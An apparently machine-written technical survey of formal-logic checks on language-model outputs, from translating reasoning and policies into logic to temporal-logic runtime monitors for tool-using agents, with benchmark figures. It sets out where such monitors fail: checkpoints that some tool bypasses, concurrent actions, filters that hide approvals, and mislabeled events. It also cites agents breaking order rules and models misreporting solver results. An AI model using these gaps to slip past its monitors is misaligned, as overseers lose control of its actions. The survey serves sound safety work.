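But the model supplies premises that would make the step true, and it may invent one. The solver rejects a premise only if it conflicts with the established statements, so a false premise such as "the sky is purple" could pass if none of them mentions the sky. VeriCoT can therefore use a model judge to check whether a document supports each premise attributed to it and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable. On the tax questions, the judge accepted 93.5% of the premises attributed to documents and 83.9% of the common-sense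 ones. If the judgments were independent, an argument that needed three common-sense premises would have all three accepted only about 59% of the time.

Adding an unstated premise can help a solver find an error that is hard to see. The preprint *VeriCoT* (2025) gives the example of whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, could deliver drugs. The reasoning correctly stated that molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass, can pass through these pores, but later concluded that large drug molecules can pass too. VeriCoT added the premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and the solver found the contradiction. This finding is only as reliable as the added premise, which came from a language model's general knowledge and not from the source.

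VeriCoT can also reject a reasoning chain because of a remark that does not affect the answer. In a puzzle about animals, one step contained the claims that a mouse eats a tiger and that no other animal eats anything. The puzzle did not support the second claim, so the step was ungrounded, but the correct conclusion did not depend on that claim.

### How well a pass predicts a right answer

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, using ProofWriter (short logic puzzles), BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts) and SARA (US tax law). The fourth column of the table is calculated from their figures.

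| Test set | Chains that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among those that failed | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (400 questions) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (340) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 81.4% |
| SARA (367) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 80.0% |

On the logic puzzles, a pass was strong evidence that the answer was right, but it added little on the biomedical and tax law sets. About 86 of the biomedical chains passed, and they had only two or three more right answers than we would expect from 86 chains picked at random. On tax law, the difference was about four answers out of 56. Either difference could be due to chance.

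A failure was also a poor sign of a wrong answer, since about four in five of the failed chains on biomedicine and tax law still reached the right answer. Many failures came from ungrounded steps, which lack support but may still be true. On tax law, rejecting every answer whose chain failed would catch about 90% of the wrong answers but also discard more than 80% of the right ones.

These figures are for final answers, although VeriCoT was designed to check reasoning steps. A chain with a correct answer may contain a false step, and the results do not show how many such steps VeriCoT caught.

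Zheng and colleagues measured this more directly with a similar method called MATP. They translated puzzles and reasoning into logic and used a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, to label each step true, false or unknown. They compared these labels with human labels on 600 samples of reasoning. The table gives macro F1, from 0 to 100, averaged over ten models that produced the reasoning.

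| Test set | Theorem prover | GPT-4o as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA-OOD (artificial puzzles) | 94.3 | 47.8 | 61.3 |
| ProofWriter | 91.2 | 49.4 | 42.4 |
| FOLIO (everyday language) | 84.4 | 45.2 | 37.6 |

The judges often rejected correct steps that combined several facts, and they confused false steps with unknown ones. However, MATP is a tool for evaluating models and uses known correct answers, which a runtime monitor would not have. If the prover's verdict on the conclusion did not match the correct answer, MATP translated the text again, up to a fixed number of attempts. This filters out many bad translations, so MATP's scores are probably higher than a monitor could achieve. The two judges are also much weaker than current models.

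*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to recompute the arithmetic and a language model to judge steps that are hard to formalize.

### Conditions that stay in plain language

Some rules contain terms that no formula can define. A content policy might ban posts that are "hateful" and "an immediate threat". The word "and" is easy to formalize, but the two descriptions are not. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) presents Logitext, a language that leaves such descriptions as text and formalizes only the logic that connects them.

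Their main example is a policy on disruptive messages. A person marks each condition in the policy and gives it a name:

- C₁: the message addresses a group
- C₂: ethnicity, gender, nationality or a similar trait defines the group
- C₃: the message shows bias, such as stereotyping
- C₄: it relates to violence
- C₅: it relates to genocide

A message is disruptive if

C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ (C₃ ∨ C₄ ∨ C₅)

To check a message, a language model decides whether each condition holds, and the solver combines the decisions. For "Americans love ice cream", C₁ and C₂ are true, while C₄ and C₅ are clearly false, so the verdict depends on whether the model considers the message a stereotype. The formula shows which judgment decided the verdict but does not make that judgment more reliable.

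The language model can also use the solver's results in later judgments. In the same policy, a message is an immediate threat only if it expresses a violent or genocidal intention and the context suggests that someone is in danger. The solver first determines whether C₄ or C₅ is true, and the language model uses the result when it considers the intention. ARc and RvLLM, by contrast, finish translating before logical reasoning begins.

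The measured benefit for checking text is mixed. In their larger test, Oh and colleagues compared Logitext with an ordinary prompt that included examples, using five legal tasks with 100 samples each and five general language tasks with 50 each. Logitext was more accurate on seven of the ten tasks, but its average accuracy was slightly lower (62% versus 64%) because it did much worse on some of the others. On one task about supply-chain disclosures, it scored 33%, compared with 72% for the ordinary prompt. Logitext did better than ordinary prompting on content moderation, but that test had only 12 messages per policy.

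Many of the failures came from wrong decisions about single conditions. A model that reads the whole text at once can sometimes reach the right verdict despite misjudging a detail, but a solver computes the verdict from the wrong value. Whether the mistake changes the verdict depends on where the condition appears in the formula. If C₄ is true, a wrong decision about C₃ has no effect, because only one of the three alternatives has to be true, but a wrong decision about C₁ can reverse the verdict. Other errors occurred because the people who marked up the text treated some lists of examples as lists of requirements.

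Stronger models also benefit less from a solver. Oh and colleagues compared models that applied a whole policy by themselves with the same models when a solver combined their decisions. The solver helped small models considerably, but the gap narrowed for stronger ones. The gap stayed wide on a different task, listing every combination of conditions that satisfies a policy, where GPT-5 missed more than 99% of the combinations that the solver found. Checking one message rarely requires such a list, but it could help policy writers find cases they had not considered.

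## Errors in translating text into logic

A solver checks only the formulas it is given, so if the translation changes the text's meaning, the verdict can be wrong even when the solver makes no error. Zheng and colleagues traced most of the failures of their theorem prover method to translation. In some cases, the language model turned "or" into "and". In another, it used different predicates for the same phrase, "referee observer", so the prover could not connect the statements. Most of RvLLM's false alarms also came from badly extracted facts.

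### Kinds of error

Mistakes in a formula's grammar, such as an unmatched bracket, are easy to find because the solver cannot read the formula, but mistakes in meaning are harder to find. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) measures the accuracy of the final answer instead of detecting them directly, but a monitor cannot do this because it does not have the correct answer. The table shows five such mistakes for an imaginary railway.

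| Error | Text | Faulty translation | Chatbot's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | Ana is 70 and Ben is 30 | Ben is 70 | "Ben gets the over-65 discount" | Wrong approval |
| Lost exception | Passengers over 65 travel free, except before 9 a.m. | Passengers over 65 travel free | "At 70, you can take the 8 a.m. train for free" | Wrong approval |
| Wrong scope | Not every ticket is refundable | Every ticket is non-refundable | "Your flexible ticket is refundable" (correct) | False alarm |
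| Missing vocabulary | Passengers with a ticket for that day may travel | Passengers with a ticket may travel, because no variable covers the date | "You may travel with yesterday's ticket" | Wrong approval |
| Ambiguity in the source | No bicycles or scooters with motors (the railway means "with motors" to cover both) | No bicycles at all, and no scooters with motors | "You may bring an ordinary bicycle" (correct) | False alarm |

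The scope error comes from one misplaced negation sign. The correct formula is ¬∀x Refundable(x), where ∀ means "every", and the faulty one is ∀x ¬Refundable(x).

The same mistake can also cause a false alarm. If the chatbot correctly tells the 70-year-old to pay for the 8 a.m. train, its answer contradicts the rule without the exception. A monitor that approves whatever follows from its rules can wrongly approve an answer when the translated rules or facts go beyond the text, or when the translation of the claim being checked leaves something out, as in AWS's example of the fake doctor's note.

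*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists further types of error, including swapped arguments and reversed conditionals. Reversing a conditional might turn "only ticket holders may travel" into "all ticket holders may travel", which would let the monitor approve an answer that allows a banned passenger with a ticket to board.

Omissions seem to be common. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) counted the errors in failed translations of requirements into linear temporal logic, which describes the order of events in time. Some translations had several errors. The translations left out part of the requirement 32 times and misstated a basic proposition 29 times. In 23 cases, behavior that violated the requirement could still satisfy the formula, so a monitor would miss the violation. Only two errors were in the grammar.

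Training removes grammar mistakes more easily than mistakes in meaning. *LOGICPO* (2025) trained models to prefer better translations, and those models made 61% fewer grammar mistakes than LINC. But they still changed predicates from one sentence to the next and made mistakes translating "neither … nor".

A fixed vocabulary helps keep predicates consistent. In *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025), a trained model translated 55% of sentences correctly by itself and 70% when given an imperfect list of predicate names. A vocabulary can also cause errors. An and colleagues found that ARc's translations of an answer could disagree when two of the policy model's variables overlapped in meaning.

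### Assumptions that legal text leaves out

Some conclusions a lawyer would draw from a contract do not follow from its words alone. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen et al., 2026) gives the example of a confidentiality agreement that covers all information disclosed, "regardless of the way or form". A reader would assume that this includes spoken information, but a solver can conclude this only with the extra premise that speech is one of those forms.

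The researchers relabeled 400 pairs of contract passages and claims by strict logic, and 109 labels changed. Of these, 89 changed from saying that the passage supported or contradicted the claim to saying that it did neither. Two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of labels (κ = 0.63), and most of their disagreements were about whether a claim needed an extra assumption.

A model that translates contracts into logic has the same difficulty and, as with VeriCoT, can invent premises. One passage required a party to return materials on request. The model added rules about permissions and about duties that outlast the contract, none of which were in the passage.

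Wang and colleagues then compared several ways of classifying claims, using 610 examples. A model could answer directly from the text, translate the text into formulas and evaluate them itself, or translate the text and use an SMT solver to evaluate the formulas. The table shows the accuracy of each method and how often the model's code for the solver remained unusable after three attempts to fix it.

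| Model | From the text | Model judges formulas | Solver judges formulas | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

For four of the five models, the solver was less accurate than the model reading the text. Unusable code explains part of the gap. The published error rates suggest that the researchers counted unusable code as a wrong answer. If so, DeepSeek's accuracy on the examples with usable code was about 59%.

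The solver also made different mistakes from the model. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly concluded that a claim followed from the contract in 17.4% of cases when it worked from the text, compared with 8.2% when the solver judged the model's formulas. However, the solver failed to recognize a claim that did follow in 18.1% of cases, compared with 6.5% for the model working from the text. A monitor that used the solver would therefore approve fewer wrong answers but leave more correct ones unapproved, as with ARc.

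A language model can misreport a solver's result even when that result is correct. In this study, the models' verdicts differed from the solver's in 15.3% to 52.5% of cases.

### Redundant translation

One safeguard is to compare several models' translations of the same text. ARc uses three models. For each pair of premises P and conclusion C that the models produce, the solver tests which of the three translations entail "if P, then C". The pair's confidence score is the share of translations that do.

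In symbols, with k translations and ⊨ for "entails", the score is

confidence(P, C) = (number of translations T for which T ⊨ (P ⇒ C) and T ⊭ ¬P) / k

The condition T ⊭ ¬P excludes translations that make the premises impossible, because impossible premises would make "if P, then C" true for any conclusion C. The solver compares meanings, so "older than 65" and "not 65 or younger" count as agreement.

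If two of the three models translate an answer about the park as "the visitor may not enter" and the third translates it as "the visitor may enter", the readings score 2/3 and 1/3. ARc's default threshold is 3/3, so it returns TranslationAmbiguous, along with the two conflicting translations and a case that fits one but not the other. With a threshold of 2/3, it would accept the majority reading and check it against the policy.

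An and colleagues measured the effect on the same answers as in their main test.

| Setting | Faulty answers approved | Valid answers approved | Precision | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 27 (4.8%) | 317 (28.0%) | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| Two of three must agree | 14 (2.5%) | 191 (16.9%) | 93.2% | 99.2% |
| All three must agree | 10 (1.8%) | 169 (14.9%) | 94.4% | 99.4% |

Requiring full agreement removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also 148 of the 317 correct ones. Much of the improvement came from approving less. Total approvals fell from 344 to 179, and removing 165 approvals at random would have left about 14 wrong ones instead of 10.

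Redundant translation cannot catch a misreading that all the models share, and they are likely to share one when a sentence has an obvious but wrong interpretation. It also checks only the translation of the chatbot's answer. If the policy model is missing an exception, even three perfect translations of the answer will be checked against the same faulty rule.

### Training a model to translate consistently

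Translating every answer several times with large models is slow and expensive. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate a larger one, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The larger model translated each training example ten times, and a solver grouped the formulas that were logically equivalent. A program then computed the entropy over the groups, much as semantic entropy does for answers in ordinary language, and used it to choose the formula for training:

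- When entropy was low, the program took a formula from the largest group.
- When entropy was medium, the larger model chose between the two largest groups.
- When entropy was high, the program either merged the top two translations or dropped the example.

On FOLIO, the logic test in everyday language, the small model's first translation was equivalent to the reference formula 15.6% of the time before training, 39.9% after ordinary training on the larger model's translations, and 44.1% with the selection by entropy. The trained model took about 4 seconds for a typical translation, compared with 17 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The results include no accuracy figure for Claude, so the two models can't be compared on accuracy. More than half of the trained model's first translations were still wrong, so it is not reliable enough to be a monitor's only translator.

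In a separate test, the trained model translated each example ten times. The largest group of equivalent formulas was right 25.9% of the time, barely better than a translation picked at random (24.1%). At least one of the ten translations was right in only 31.5% of cases, so in the other 68.5%, any translations that agreed with each other were wrong.

### Round-trip checks

Another safeguard is to translate a formula back into English and then into logic again. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use it to check formulas for which no correct version exists to compare with:

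1. A model translates the rule into a formula.
2. In a separate call, without the original rule, it translates the formula back into English.
3. In another separate call, it translates that English version into a second formula.
4. An SMT solver searches for a case in which one formula is true and the other false. If no such case exists, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

If the formulas differ, a model examines all four texts and identifies the earliest translation that changed the meaning. The system redoes that translation and any that depend on it, then tests again, for up to three rounds.

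Amrollahi and colleagues tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They compared repair guided by diagnosis with two alternatives, redoing a randomly chosen translation and starting again from the original rule. The table shows the share of rules that passed. The GPT-5.2 figures exclude one wildlife rule for which the model produced no usable formula.

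| Rules and model | No repair | Random repair | Starting again | Repair after diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic, GPT | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% |

Diagnosis worked better with Claude than with GPT. GPT placed the fault in the initial formula in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules, so the system redid nearly everything each time. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT did the rest, the shares rose to 90.7% and 94.7%. Much of GPT's problem came from the instruction to check the translations in order and stop at the first fault. Without that instruction, GPT placed the fault in the initial formula in only 9% and 16% of cases. Claude's advantage over starting again was less certain on the wildlife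 rules, where it disappeared in two repeat runs.

A pass does not show that the formula matches the original rule. Suppose the rule is "passengers over 65 travel free, except before 9 a.m." and the initial formula loses the exception. An accurate translation back into English is "passengers over 65 travel free", and an accurate translation of that sentence gives a formula equivalent to the initial one, so the rule passes even though the exception is missing. If both later translations are accurate, the rule will always pass, however wrong the initial formula is, because neither translation uses the original text.

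The check can still give some indirect evidence, since a rule that is hard to translate once may be hard to translate again. One of the researchers compared 25 of Claude's initial formulas with the original rules without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that failed, eight were faithful and three had minor errors, so most of the failures were false alarms about the initial formula, though the sample is small.

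Much of the rise from 44.7% to 85.3% with repair may reflect better round trips rather than better initial formulas. About three-quarters of Claude's diagnoses for traffic rules blamed a later translation, and redoing a later translation leaves the initial formula unchanged.

Comparing the English version with the original rule could reveal a lost exception. Before any repair, an entailment classifier judged the two texts unrelated or contradictory for 15% of the rules that passed and 24% of those that failed. However, such classifiers are unreliable on legal language. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) cautions that no automated system can verify a translation with high certainty, and that even experts may need time to find the error in a plausible formula.

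After every kind of repair, 26 rules still failed with at least one of the models. Some needed a predicate that the vocabulary lacked, and others had nested "and" and "or" conditions or numerical limits that depended on another variable. Exceptions also caused failures, because the English version could turn an exception into a positive statement, which the next translation then reversed. The method treats each rule separately, so it cannot handle a definition or exception in another section of the law.

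### Testing rules on worked cases

Worked examples with known results, where they exist, can test the formulas without relying on a model's reading of the text. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) did this for 26 US federal and state tax forms. Language models turned the instructions for each line of a form into a small program. The researchers ran these programs on completed tax returns, and the models repaired any program whose results differed from those on the return. The final test used separate returns written by accountants.

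Han and colleagues compared revising the whole program after a failure with revising only the lines that gave wrong values. The table shows the share of test returns with every line correct.

| Model and tax year | No repair | Whole program | Wrong lines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6, 2025 | 95.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 2025 | 52.5% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2025 | 55.0% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
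| GPT-6, 2024 | 100% | 86.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 2024 | 92.2% | 76.5% | 92.2% |

Current models can therefore translate long sets of rules very accurately, at least when the instructions are as explicit as those on tax forms. Repairing the programs helped a great deal on the 2025 forms, but revising the whole program made the 2024 results worse. The returns used for repair ran only 44% of the programs' branches (the alternative paths for different circumstances), so a program could handle all of those returns correctly and still be wrong for less common cases.

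A single bad rule can also make many answers wrong. After a repair step for wrong lines, GPT-5.5, an older model, got 91.4% of the individual lines right for 2024 but only 35.3% of the tax returns. The main cause was one mistake in the line that calculates refunds, which made every return with a refund wrong.

To look for errors that the tests had missed, Han and colleagues picked 50 lines at random and had a coding agent compare Claude Opus 5.5's version of each with a reference version. The agent proved that the two versions were equivalent for 43 lines and found cases in which they gave different results for the other seven. Claude's version was wrong in six of the seven. In one, the program searched for a spouse's date of birth under a label that was missing its colon, never found it, and so never counted a spouse as 65 or older. The seventh mistake was in the reference version, which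 gave some widowed taxpayers $400,000 where the instructions specify $200,000.

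## Checking rules about order across conversations and agent actions

RvLLM and ARc check one text at a time, but some errors appear only over several steps. A customer service agent that must confirm a customer's identity before issuing a refund may do both in the wrong order. A chatbot's eighth message may contradict its second. Each step can pass when checked alone, so a monitor has to check the whole sequence.

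### A rule and its monitor

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators that refer to other moments in a trace. Four of them cover most rules about order.

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G p | p holds now and at every later step | G ¬shareCardNumber: the agent never shares a card number |
| F p | p holds now or at some later step | F sendReceipt: the agent sends a receipt sooner or later |
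| p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | ¬ship U pay: nothing ships until the customer pays, and the customer does pay |
| O p | p holds now or held at some earlier step | O confirm: the agent has confirmed the customer's identity |

Take the rule that an agent may issue a refund only if it has already confirmed the customer's identity. In symbols:

G (refund ⇒ O confirm)

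The formula ¬refund U confirm is stricter because it also requires a confirmation to happen at some point. A conversation with neither a refund nor a confirmation would break it.

A program can turn the first formula into a state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and may change state after each event. This rule needs three states:

- **Waiting:** there has been no refund and no confirmation. The verdict is inconclusive.
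- **Cleared:** the confirmation came first. The verdict is satisfied.
- **Broken:** a refund came first. The verdict is violated.

The machine starts in Waiting. A confirmation moves it to Cleared, a refund moves it to Broken, and other events have no effect. It never leaves Cleared or Broken.

| Event | State afterward | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The customer asks for a refund | Waiting | Inconclusive |
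| 2. The agent looks up the order | Waiting | Inconclusive |
| 3. The agent issues the refund | Broken | Violated |
| 4. The agent confirms the customer's identity | Broken | Violated |
| 5. The agent closes the conversation | Broken | Violated |

The confirmation in step 4 comes too late to change the verdict. If steps 3 and 4 had been swapped, the machine would have reached Cleared after step 3 and stayed there, because under this rule one confirmation covers all later refunds.

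The monitor stores only its current state, so checking an event takes no longer after 5,000 events than after five. Language models that read a whole log have more trouble with long sequences. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) found in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* that model judges became less accurate as the relevant events got further apart and as the number of rules and kinds of event grew. In their method, TRAC, a language model only labels the events, and a program checks their order. Even with small models as labelers, TRAC matched or outperformed frontier models that judged the logs on their own.

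After each event, TRAC rewrites the rule into what the rest of the run must satisfy. Suppose the rule is that every invoice must eventually be paid, written G (invoice ⇒ F paid). When an invoice arrives, the remaining requirement becomes F paid ∧ G (invoice ⇒ F paid). A payment removes F paid, however late it comes.

### Turning messages and tool calls into events

A tool call is easy to turn into an event because it already has a name, arguments and a result. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as the event. In AgenticRV, Ferrando's system for connecting several monitors to one agent, an approval counts only after the approval function succeeds. A risky action counts as soon as the agent requests it, since the monitor has to check it before it takes effect. AgenticRV does not treat the model's own statement that someone has approved an action as evidence of approval.

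Simple keyword matching can mislabel tools. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) used patterns of English words to sort tool calls into types. Their pattern for approvals included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also appeared in the names of unrelated Slack tools. The patterns also misclassified some tools that only read data as approvals or payments. Correcting these errors raised the detection rate in one test from 61.6% to 70.1%.

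Messages are harder to label because someone can confirm an identity or promise a refund in many different words. A language model can label them, but one wrong label may affect every later verdict. If the labeler misses the confirmation, the refund monitor stays in Waiting and raises a false alarm at the next refund. If each message has an independent 1% chance of being mislabeled, a 30-message conversation has a 26% chance of at least one wrong label (1 − 0.99³⁰), although many such errors would not affect the verdict.

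### Conversations

*Temporal guardrails for LLM conversations* (Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents TemporalGuard, which applies temporal rules to conversations with language models. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), TemporalGuard uses past-time logic to check a conversation up to the current point, and Cohen and colleagues also address how to extract temporal formulas from language.

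Past-time operators such as O suit conversations because they depend only on messages that already exist. The monitor can therefore decide whether the latest message is acceptable without waiting for the next one. For example, suppose an airline's chatbot first tells a passenger that a ticket is nonrefundable and later says it is refundable. The following rule would catch the contradiction:

G ¬(O saysRefundable ∧ O saysNonrefundable)

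The monitor raises an alarm at the second statement. However, this would be a false alarm if the passenger had two tickets with different conditions. To avoid this, the rule has to apply to each ticket t separately:

G ∀t ¬(O saysRefundable(t) ∧ O saysNonrefundable(t))

This version uses first-order temporal logic, which adds "for every" and "there is" to temporal logic. The Runtime Verification 2026 conference program lists a paper by Cohen and three colleagues on monitoring conversations with this logic. The rule still covers only one kind of contradiction, and someone has to anticipate every other kind.

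### Enforcing a rule while the model writes

Agent-C checks an agent's tool calls while the model is still generating them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a shop's rule that an agent must identify a customer before doing anything else. In one test, a customer asked to return a camera and gave an order number. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that checks outputs against a written policy, looked up the order and disclosed its details without first identifying the customer.

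In Agent-C's rule language, the developer writes that a search for the customer must come before any call that retrieves an order. The rule also requires that the search found a customer, that the order exists, and that it belongs to that customer. Without the last condition, a customer could identify themselves and then see someone else's order, even though the calls came in the right sequence.

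Agent-C enforces the rule in four steps:

1. As the model writes a tool call, a program reads the partial text and works out which call it is.
2. The program looks up any facts it needs, such as who owns the order.
3. An SMT solver checks whether the log would still satisfy the rule with this call added.
4. If not, the program goes back and has the model generate a different call, making the rejected one less likely. This continues until a call passes or the program reaches a limit on attempts.

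Commercial services do not provide the probabilities needed to revise a call token by token, so Agent-C has their models generate the whole call again.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. They measured conformance, which is how well the agent followed the rules on tool use, and utility, which is the share of tasks it completed without breaking those rules.

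| Model | Conformance alone | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility alone | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Open models gained more, with average conformance rising from 38% without protection to 74% with DynaGuard, 82% with the rule-based monitor AgentSpec, and 100% with Agent-C. On the shop tasks, Qwen3-32B's utility rose from 26% alone to 53% with Agent-C, but fell to 10% with DynaGuard. A guard that stops an agent without steering it to a permitted action can leave most tasks unfinished.

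The 100% scores follow from the design, because Agent-C does not release a call that breaks an encoded rule. The scores show that the enforcement worked, but not that the encoded rules would cover everything a real company requires. Part of the gain in utility comes from how utility is defined, since a task completed by breaking a rule counts as a failure.

### Contracts and unfinished duties

Some rules require a later action instead of an earlier one. For example, a shop may require an agent to send a receipt after every refund:

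G (refund ⇒ F receipt)

If a rule requires the agent to send a receipt after a refund, a missing receipt does not violate it while the conversation continues, because the agent may still send one. ContrAgent, the system Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) present in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, handles such rules by giving a separate verdict when the session ends. It keeps the rule active after the refund and marks it as failed if the agent has not sent a receipt by then.

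Each ContrAgent contract consists of an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent's behavior. For instance, the assumption may be that a company database provides valid refund limits, and the guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within those limits. If the database supplies invalid limits, ContrAgent reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent.

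ContrAgent compiles each contract into a state machine, which can check actions before they happen or replay a finished log. During a run, it blocks only actions that would make a violation permanent. Xiao and colleagues prove that the live check and the replay agree when the assumption holds and every possible violation becomes permanent at some step. The refund-after-confirmation rule meets the second condition, but the receipt rule does not, so only the check at the end can detect a missing receipt.

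The machines receive the results of fixed tests, such as which tool the agent called, whether an argument matches a pattern, or how many calls it has made. The check uses no language model, so the same log always gets the same verdict. On four benchmarks, ContrAgent was competitive with model judges, trained classifiers and other guards, and its live checks were orders of magnitude faster per call. However, a fixed text pattern can miss a message with the same meaning in different words.

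If the agent first writes a complete plan, a checker can also find a missing required action before the run. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, turns the plan into a state machine and searches all its paths for one that breaks a rule, such as one that opens a security ticket but never resolves or escalates it. It then describes the faulty path to the model, which can repair the plan before calling any tools. CaMeLoT ignores the conditions that control loops and branches, so it may reject a safe plan because of a path that could never occur. Rules that depend on facts known only during the run still need runtime checks.

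Writing the formulas is another source of error. When Nikolaou and colleagues had models write formulas directly for 97 tasks, only 182 of GPT-4.1 nano's 655 formulas were usable, mostly because it invented names for events. Claude Haiku 4.5 made one such mistake in 494 formulas. CaMeLoT instead has the model choose from ten templates, such as "b only after a", and an ordinary program writes the formula. All 182 formulas produced this way were usable, but the actions they required matched the known solution exactly on 85 of the 97 tasks.

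### What a monitor has to receive

A monitor never receives everything that happens. AgenticRV filters the events for each monitor, partly to keep private data out of it. Ferrando proves when such a filter still allows exact verdicts. Let h be a history, view(h) what the monitor receives of it, and verdict(h) the correct verdict. An exact monitor exists if and only if, for all possible histories h and h′,

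view(h) = view(h′) implies verdict(h) = verdict(h′)

If two histories produce the same view but need different verdicts, any monitor gives both the same verdict and is wrong about one of them. A detector that does not receive the current deposit limit fails for this reason. If histories with the same view always need the same verdict, a monitor can return that verdict for each view. This proves that a correct monitor exists in that case, but does not show how to build one efficiently.

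Ferrando tested a filter that hid evidence in this way. An agent handling computer incidents had to get approval for an incident before sending a report about it. When the filter removed the incident numbers, approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B looked the same as approval and a report for A, so the monitor allowed the report on B. With the incident numbers, the monitor blocked all six reports that broke a rule and allowed both permitted ones. Another filter removed the approvals, and the monitor then blocked both permitted reports.

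Dropping events that seem irrelevant can also change a verdict. Suppose an approval expires after six steps, and an agent runs eight diagnostic tests between getting approval and making a repair. The approval has expired by the time of the repair, but if the filter drops the tests, the repair appears to come immediately after the approval.

### What it takes to prevent an action

A correct verdict does not prevent anything if it arrives after the action. Ferrando proves that an agent's completed actions will never break a rule if four conditions hold:

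- Every action with an effect passes through a checkpoint that can hold it back.
- The checkpoint handles one action at a time and has an accurate record of what has already happened.
- The monitor rejects every action that would break the rule.
- A rejected action does not go ahead, and neither does any action if the monitor fails.

The proof goes step by step. The agent has broken no rule before its first action. If the checkpoint blocks an action, the record of completed actions doesn't change. If it releases an action, the monitor has already checked that the record will still satisfy the rule with that action added. The record therefore satisfies the rule after every step.

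The argument fails if even one tool bypasses the checkpoint, because the monitor can't block actions taken through that tool. It can also fail if the checkpoint handles two actions at once. Suppose a shop allows one refund per order, and an agent requests two for the same order simultaneously. If the checkpoint checks both requests before recording either, it will allow both.

The record must also distinguish attempted actions from completed ones. In the five-event example, the refund monitor stays in Broken after a refund without confirmation. If a checkpoint had blocked that refund, a monitor that counted attempts would still reject later refunds, even after the agent confirmed the customer's identity. A monitor that counted only completed actions would still be in Waiting and would allow a refund after confirmation. Whether to stop the whole task or let the agent try again after an alarm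 is a separate decision.

### Detection and false alarms on recorded runs

Kekatos and colleagues measured how well general rules about order work on existing logs of agents using tools. They replayed the logs through MonPoly, a monitor for first-order temporal logic, without running any agent. Five rules required approval before a risky kind of action: deleting something, disabling a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a device's settings. The deletion rule, for example, was

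G ∀a (destructive(a) ⇒ O approved(a))

The logs came from the STAC, AgentDojo and R-Judge benchmarks. The table covers STAC and AgentDojo, and its AgentDojo figures are for runs with GPT-4o.

| Recorded runs | Number | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, STAC | 483 | 347 (71.8%) |
| Harmful, AgentDojo | 1,931 | 1,354 (70.1%) |
| Harmless, AgentDojo | 123 | 36 (29.3%) |

If 50 of 1,000 runs were harmful, a monitor with the AgentDojo rates would flag about 35 of them and about 278 harmless runs, so about one alarm in nine would be correct. The false alarm rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 38%. Kekatos and colleagues consider these general rules suitable for choosing runs for people to review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

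The main problem was that AgentDojo's logs do not record approvals, so the monitor could not distinguish approved payments from unapproved ones and raised an alarm at every payment. Ferrando's first result rules out an exact monitor in this situation. A list of risky tools would have given the same verdicts. On banking tasks, which involve many payments, the rules flagged 97% of the harmful runs but also 79% of the harmless ones. On travel tasks, they flagged 17% of the harmful runs and 11% of the harmless ones.

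Two other monitoring programs, one with a formally verified core, flagged exactly the same 347 STAC runs as MonPoly, so the monitoring software was not the problem. Rules that used more of the recorded data, such as where a payee's details came from, were better at separating harmful runs from harmless ones. Kekatos and colleagues therefore propose that benchmarks record 12 kinds of information that such rules need.

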